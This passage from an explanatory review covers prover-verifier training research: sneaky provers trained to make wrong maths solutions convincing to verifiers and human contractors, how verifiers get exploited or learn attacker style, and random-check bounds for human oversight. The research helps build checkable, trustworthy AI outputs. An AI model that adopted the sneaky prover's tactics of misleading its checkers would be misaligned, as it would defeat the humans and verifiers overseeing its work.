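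These attacks were adaptive, since each prover was trained against the verifier it was meant to mislead. The gated and score-only rewards had not been used in training these verifiers, so the attacks were partly new, but every attacker was the same kind of model, with the same starting point and learning algorithm. This is like testing an image classifier with a new PGD run and two different losses. The result does not cover a search for misleading strings, a human attacker or a prover from another model family.

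Kirchner and colleagues say that their attacks are far from complete and that they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the same model family. They recommend adding common white-box and black-box attacks on language models. They use the number of steps to measure how much effort an attack takes, which is safer than treating 8,000 failed steps as proof that no attack exists.

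Another test measured how often the verifier gave its highest score to a correct solution, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover. Verifiers from later rounds did better, even with many candidates. The equal split controls for the prover's improving accuracy, but the test didn't include solutions written to mislead the verifier being tested.

Training works only if the verifier is neither too weak nor too strong. With a verifier 1/10,000 the size of the prover, training was unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions became hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Poor training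 settings could also explain both failures, because the researchers tuned the mix of training examples for only one verifier size.

### When the verifier learns to recognise the attacker

The gated reward gave worse results in training. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 instead of rising steadily. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles. Nearly all the helpful prover's solutions are correct and nearly all the sneaky prover's are incorrect, so a verifier can do well by recognising the style without checking the maths.

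To test this, they trained a very small model to tell the provers apart. Under the relative reward, it distinguished them almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but barely better than chance in the last round. Under the gated reward, the provers remained easy to distinguish throughout. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, since something other than the provers' styles might have limited the verifier.

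This would resemble label leaking in FGSM training on images, where the network also learns to recognise one kind of attack and gains little protection from others.

The score-only reward illustrates the problem of new attack types. Kirchner and colleagues also ran whole training schemes with this reward, in which a single prover with no assigned role tried to get high scores. For most verifier sizes, later provers took longer to exploit the verifier. But against attackers trained with either of the other two rewards, these verifiers improved in some rounds but not in others.

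### Can people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, and used the small verifier as a stand-in for a person. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. They excluded problems for which a prover's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, as well as four contractors who did no better than chance.

Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably. With prover-verifier training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the initial model's, and more of them were correct. But it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80%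 for the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The evidence on misleading people is weaker. The contractors became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with only ten people and a one-minute time limit. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

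GPT-4 rated the average part of a sneaky solution as more valid from round to round, but still rated the worst part as clearly wrong. Some solutions that the small verifier scored highly were still crude. One from late in round 3 counted 14 days between 1 November and 28 February, then divided 70 by 75 and got 16.67. A person with a little time would easily see the mistake.

### Separating solving from explaining

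The helpful prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so making the explanation easier to check may interfere with solving the problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides this work between two models. A solver is trained only for correctness. A translator must then rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and tries to make a wrong answer convincing.

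Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier chooses first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. In the theory, the faithful translator argues for the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, but in the experiments it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer more convincing than average.

They used a 7-billion-parameter model for the solver and translators, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

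| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system had to be about as accurate as the solver. The comparison with ordinary training may also exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its loss of accuracy.

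The evidence that the translations are easier to check is weak. Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and better organised, but did not ask people to judge them. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. This attack adapted to the verifier but was the same kind as in training, and Kim and Lee report only two rounds.

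### Random changes and random checks

Training a sneaky prover takes a lot of computation, so some researchers look for a substitute. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar game between a model that searches for evidence and a model that answers from it, but adds noise to the evidence instead of training an adversary. In theory, the noise stands in for a sneaky searcher that finds adequate but difficult evidence, which the answering model wrongly refuses to use. This tests completeness more than soundness. Noise also does not adapt to the model's weaknesses, so a model that withstands it may still fail under a change chosen to fool it, as image classifiers do.

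Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, look for a guarantee that holds against any prover. A person reviews a model's claim through a series of small checks and accepts it only after enough of them have passed. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most $q$ if the person carries it out properly, and the person does so with probability at least $c$. The chance that a false claim passes $n$ checks is then at most

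$$\left(1 - c(1-q)\right)^n,$$

even if the prover adapts its answers to the earlier questions. With $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.99$, five checks reduce this chance to about 3%.

The bound $q$ has to come from the task. For example, a reviewer can check one of a conference schedule's 100 requirements at random. If the schedule violates a single requirement, the false claim that it meets them all passes one check with probability 0.99, and the reviewer needs 299 perfect checks to bring the risk below 5%. Some mathematical claims allow much stronger random checks. A trained verifier has no such bound, because its errors may all lie where a prover can find them.

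Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also ran simulations that replaced the person with a second language model. In two stress tests, they instructed the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. But they did not train the prover against the verifier, so an adaptive prover might succeed more often.
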